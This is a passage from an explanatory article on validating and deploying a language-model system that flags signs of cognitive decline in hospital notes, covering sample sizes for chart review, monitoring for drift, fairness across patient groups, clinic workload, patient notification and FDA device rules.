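Only patients with a concern count towards sensitivity, so they determine the size of the sample. The usual formula is:

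n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) ÷ d²

Here n is the number of patients with a concern, s is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin of error. For a sensitivity of 62% and a margin of ten percentage points either way, n is about 91. At 10% prevalence, clinicians would have to label about 910 charts to find that many. The table gives the approximate number of charts for other cases.

| Prevalence | Within 10 points | Within 5 points |
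|---:|---:|---:|
| 33% | 280 | 1,100 |
| 10% | 910 | 3,630 |
| 3% | 3,030 | 12,100 |

If a chart takes ten minutes to review, 910 charts take about 150 hours, and a second reviewer doubles that. The hospital can save some of this work by running the system first. Suppose it flags 8% of several thousand patients. Clinicians then review 100 randomly chosen flagged patients and find a concern in 78, and review 530 randomly chosen unflagged patients and find a concern in 22. Flagged patients with a concern therefore make up about 6.2% of everyone screened (78% of 8%), and missed patients make up about 3.8% (22/530 of 92%). Sensitivity is 6.2 ÷ (6.2 + 3.8), or 62%. This estimate has about the same margin of error as before but requires only 630 charts. Most of the charts have to come from unflagged patients because the missed cases are in that group.

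Adapting the prompt takes even more labels. Tian's refinement set probably had about 36 patients with a concern, and at 10% prevalence a hospital would need to review about 360 randomly chosen charts to find that many. Searching by diagnosis code would be quicker, but the agents would then refine the prompt mainly on obvious cases, which may be one reason the original system did worse in its second test.

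Before it sees the result, the hospital should also decide what miss rate it will accept. The panel behind the Alzheimer's Association's draft guideline would tolerate about 15%, while Tian's system missed 38%. With a limit of 25%, missing 25% of 91 patients would not be good enough, because the true rate could easily be higher. The system could miss no more than 14 of the 91 for the whole 95% confidence interval to fall below that limit. A looser limit makes sense if the system only adds to what doctors already do, and a stricter one if anyone plans to test fewer patients because of it.

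### When the notes or the model change

A good result can go out of date when the way notes are written changes. A new template might move relatives' worries into a tick box that the system never reads. Software that drafts notes from a recording of the visit might include more of what relatives say than a hurried doctor would, or it might leave their remarks out. Tian's team told TechTarget that real-world use would need continued monitoring.

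Waiting for doctors to report problems is unlikely to work. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that a European university hospital built into its records system to answer doctors' questions and draft notes. After a month's trial with 28 doctors, the hospital opened it to everyone, and 1,028 people used it over the next five months. They sent less feedback than the doctors in the trial had, and Yuksel concludes that hospitals also need automated monitoring. The problem is worse for a screening system, because a doctor may complain about a false alarm but sees no alert when the system misses someone.

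The hospital can keep its labelled charts and run the system on them again after any change to the model or prompt. Those old charts can't show whether doctors have started writing differently, so clinicians also need to label new ones. If they checked 50 unflagged patients a month, they would check 600 a year. At 10% prevalence and the reported accuracy, about 25 of those patients would have a concern, and a much larger number would be a warning. Counting flags takes almost no work, but a fall in the count could mean that fewer patients have concerns or that the system is missing more of them.

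### Whose worries reach the notes

Karin Verspoor, the outside researcher who questioned whether the results would carry over to other hospitals, told Live Science that the quality of the notes limits what the system can detect. She argued that only optimising the system across varied clinical settings could address this. That should help where doctors use different words for the same thing, but changing the prompt cannot recover information that nobody recorded.

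The research proposal *A deep learning algorithm to detect signs of cognitive impairment* describes the kind of broader test she has in mind, though for a different program. The test would use records from Mass General Brigham, the University of Wisconsin-Madison and a university health centre in San Antonio, Texas.

Notes may also vary between patients at the same hospital. ABC7's *New UCLA AI tool targets Alzheimer's cases often missed in early diagnosis* reports that Black people and Latinos are more likely than others to get Alzheimer's disease but less likely to be diagnosed. Part of that gap could come from the notes. A visit through an interpreter may leave less time to hear a relative's concerns, and someone who rarely sees a doctor has few notes to read. This is a guess, because diagnosis rates are only indirect evidence of what doctors write. If doctors instead record these patients'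 symptoms but don't follow up, a system that reads the notes would narrow the gap.

The UCLA team trained its program, which uses data such as diagnoses and age, to recognise cases in underrepresented groups more precisely. A hospital using Pythia could likewise require the prompt to reach its targets in each group as well as overall, but it would have to label extra charts from the smaller groups. A group that makes up 15% of patients would contribute only about 14 of the 91 cases in the sample. If the system found nine of them, its true sensitivity in that group could be from about 39% to 84%.

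Even with a large sample of charts, a hospital could miss the most serious kind of unfairness, which arises when doctors record memory trouble less often in one group than in another. Suppose 100 English speakers and 100 Spanish speakers have memory trouble, and doctors mention it in the charts of 80 English speakers and 40 Spanish speakers. If the system finds three quarters of the recorded cases in each group, its measured sensitivity is 75% for both, but it flags 60 English speakers and only 30 Spanish speakers. Chart reviewers would not notice the difference, because they read the same notes. The hospital could detect it only by offering memory tests to a random sample of each group.

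### From flag to appointment

Julia Adler-Milstein, who studies health information systems at the University of California, San Francisco, and did not work on the study, told Live Science that a useful flag has to be accurate, reach the right person on the care team and lead to a clear next step.

Lidia Moura told TechTarget that "if you ask providers to do extra work, adoption fails". The system flags patients without extra work from providers, but someone has to act on each flag. Among 10,000 older patients at 10% prevalence, the reported accuracy implies 800 flags, 620 correct and 180 wrong. Giving all 800 people a 20-minute memory test would take about 270 hours. If half of them then needed a memory clinic that had ten new appointments a week, they would fill those appointments for 40 weeks. Most US primary care clinicians already report too few dementia specialists nearby.

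The first scan would cause most of that load, because it covers years of notes at once. A hospital could release the flags in batches sized to its free appointments, perhaps beginning with patients whose notes describe trouble with medicines or money. The hospital should count those appointments before switching the system on.

In the Indianapolis trial, messages to doctors' inboxes did not increase diagnoses when the algorithm was used alone, so sending a flag to the patient's primary care doctor may not be enough. A nurse could first read the passages behind each flag, set aside patients who already have a diagnosis or whose confusion cleared up when an infection did, and book a longer visit for the rest. At that visit the doctor could test the patient's memory, review their medicines and ask about mood and hearing. The clinic could also send a short questionnaire beforehand. Regenstrief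 Institute's *Improving early detection of cognitive impairment in primary care* (2026) similarly proposes combining existing records with patients' own reports to choose who needs further assessment.

Doctors may still hesitate to use the system. *End User and Primary Care Physicians' Perspectives on Digital Innovations*, a 2025 paper, reports views on a mat that monitors sleep for signs of dementia risk. Potential users generally accepted the idea. Primary care doctors were reluctant to offer the mat without clear guidelines, evidence of benefit and a definite next step after the result. A hospital can write its own guidelines and choose the next step, but it cannot yet show doctors that flags from Tian's system help patients.

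The hospital also has to consider the 9,200 people without a flag, about 380 of whom would have a concern in their notes. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on programs that advise clinicians, warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. One form is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. A green tick or the words "no concern found" beside a patient's name would encourage this, so the system should display nothing for patients without a flag. Once doctors are used to seeing flags, they may still take a missing flag to mean that there is no concern, so staff training should include the share of patients that the system misses.

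### Should patients know that software reads their notes?

A hospital could scan every chart without patients noticing, so it must decide whether to tell them. US privacy law generally lets it use records for treatment and for improving its own care without asking each patient, so this is largely an ethical decision.

Requiring permission would exclude many of the people the system should find. Someone with a failing memory may never answer a letter asking for it, and at the Indianapolis clinics that used a questionnaire, only about a fifth of patients completed the three-minute form. Doctors also read old notes without asking permission, and one could argue that a program only does this more thoroughly.

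Patients who would decline a memory test cannot decline a scan of their notes if nobody tells them about it. In *Older Primary Care Patients' Attitudes and Willingness to Screen for Dementia* (2015), Fowler, Perkins and colleagues surveyed older patients about the benefits and risks of dementia screening, then offered them a screening test by telephone. Those who refused had seen less benefit in screening than those who accepted, and were less willing to be screened for conditions such as depression and cancer. At least some of them probably had a settled preference against screening, but a system that reads clinical notes would screen them anyway.

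The closest study of patients' attitudes to record-based flags is *Patient and caregiver perspectives on a tool to increase recognition* (Palazzo, Hsu and colleagues, 2021). The researchers held five focus groups near Seattle in 2018 to discuss eRADAR, the risk score later tested in California and Washington. The 40 participants included four people with dementia, nine with mild cognitive impairment and six carers. Most liked the idea and said they would choose it for themselves or their relatives. One compared it to checking blood results on a phone. But another, who thought nobody could do anything to help, asked, "Do I really want to know that?" Others worried about false alarms and about who would see the scores.

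This support is weak evidence that patients would accept secret scanning, because the participants had just heard the tool described. They had also volunteered, and more than half had studied beyond a four-year degree. eRADAR does not read the text of notes, and people may feel differently about software that reads what a patient's daughter told the doctor in confidence.

A public notice with a simple way to opt out seems the best compromise, because it would include people who never answer letters while respecting those who object. The hospital should still ask before testing anyone's memory. Palazzo and colleagues' participants wanted a doctor who knew them to tell them about a flag, and they wanted family involved early. One suggested calling the next step a "cognitive evaluation", because a patient who hears "possible dementia" may take in nothing else. Some confused a high score with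 a diagnosis even during the discussion, so a doctor would need to explain the difference.

### A flag in the record

Other people may also confuse the two. One participant in Palazzo and colleagues' study asked how a risk label would affect their care, and feared that criminals would target anyone labelled at risk of dementia.

Companies that sell long-term care insurance commonly ask applicants for access to their medical records, and an underwriter who found a flag might delay or refuse a policy even if the patient later tested normally. Driving rules differ between states. A flag does not establish a diagnosis or an inability to drive, but it may reasonably lead a doctor to ask about recent accidents. Employers do not usually see patients' records, but pilots, lorry drivers and others who need a medical certificate for their work might have to explain a flag to an examiner. Any of these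 consequences would be undeserved for the 180 people with false alarms in the earlier example.

These risks depend partly on where the hospital keeps a flag and for how long. Estiri told Live Science that he wants the system's findings, with the reasons for them, to appear "as part of the clinical record itself". Doctors could then find them easily, but US patients can now read most of their records online, so the woman with the electricity bill might see her flag before anyone had called her. The hospital could instead hold new flags in a separate work list, and add to the record only after a clinician has spoken to the patient. It should delete flags that turn out to be wrong, and never copy one into the problem list.

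### What local running does for privacy

Running the model locally keeps the notes away from outside companies. Bruce (2026), in *Hospital-run AI rivals cloud models in flagging urgent portal messages*, reports that Mass General Brigham tested six models on 1,303 messages from patients, and that one local model matched the cloud tools. OpenAI's GPT-5 missed none of the 134 urgent messages. Sorting messages is a different task from finding faint signs across years of notes, but the result suggests that a hospital can use a local model without losing much accuracy. Local models can also be large. The one in Yuksel's hospital had 235 billion parameters, nearly 30 times as many as the version of Llama in Tian's system.

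The hospital needs to restrict access to the system's results and log every use of them, even when the notes stay inside the hospital. The results form a new list of older people with suspected memory trouble, which would be valuable to a fraudster and tempting to a curious employee. Validation also requires reviewers to read hundreds of full charts, most of them belonging to people with no cognitive concern.

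Pythia writes the prompt from explanations of real patients' notes, so the prompt could reveal an unusual detail about one patient. Someone should read the finished prompt before the hospital shares it with another hospital.

### Is it a medical device?

Software that helps clinicians diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device in the United States. Its developer may then need FDA clearance or approval before marketing it. The law exempts a program that meets all four criteria below. The FDA explains how it interprets them in nonbinding guidance.

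| Criterion | Tian's system |
|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings | Meets it, because it reads only text |
| It works from medical information about a patient | Meets it, because notes and discharge summaries qualify |
| It gives a health professional recommendations, not a specific diagnosis or directive | Depends on the wording of the flag and who receives it |
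| It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation | Depends on what appears with the flag |

The third criterion used to be a serious obstacle. National Law Review's *FDA Issues Final Guidance* reports that the FDA's earlier guidance treated a message that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease as a specific diagnostic output. A flag for cognitive decline is very close to such a message. The January 2026 text no longer contains the phrase. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the FDA will now not enforce the device rules against a program that gives only one recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria.

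It is debatable whether a flag fits that description. A formal assessment may be the only sensible advice for some patients, but for others a doctor might first stop a sleeping pill or check their hearing. The hospital would have a stronger case if the message offered several next steps, since the FDA accepts a list of follow-up options for a professional to consider. A message reading "probable dementia" would be much harder to defend.

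The FDA's definition of a health professional includes nurses, psychologists and social workers, so a nurse could sort the flags. Sending the flags straight to patients or their families would make the software a medical device.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA gives an example that closely resembles Tian's system. A program reads a patient's medical record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and doctors have plenty of time to consider its advice. The FDA still counts it as a device because doctors cannot tell which information the program considered or which factors mattered most. They also lack the details of the training and test data needed to judge whether the results apply to their own patients.

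A bare "yes" from Tian's specialist would fail for the same reasons. The hospital would have to show the dated passages that support each flag and point out any gaps in the notes. Exact quotations would be better than the model's account of its reasoning, because a doctor can check them against the chart. Doctors would also need a plain description of how the team developed and tested the prompt, which patients it used, and how many cases the prompt missed. A hospital that builds its own version with Pythia has no vendor to write that description, but its local chart review would provide most of the figures.
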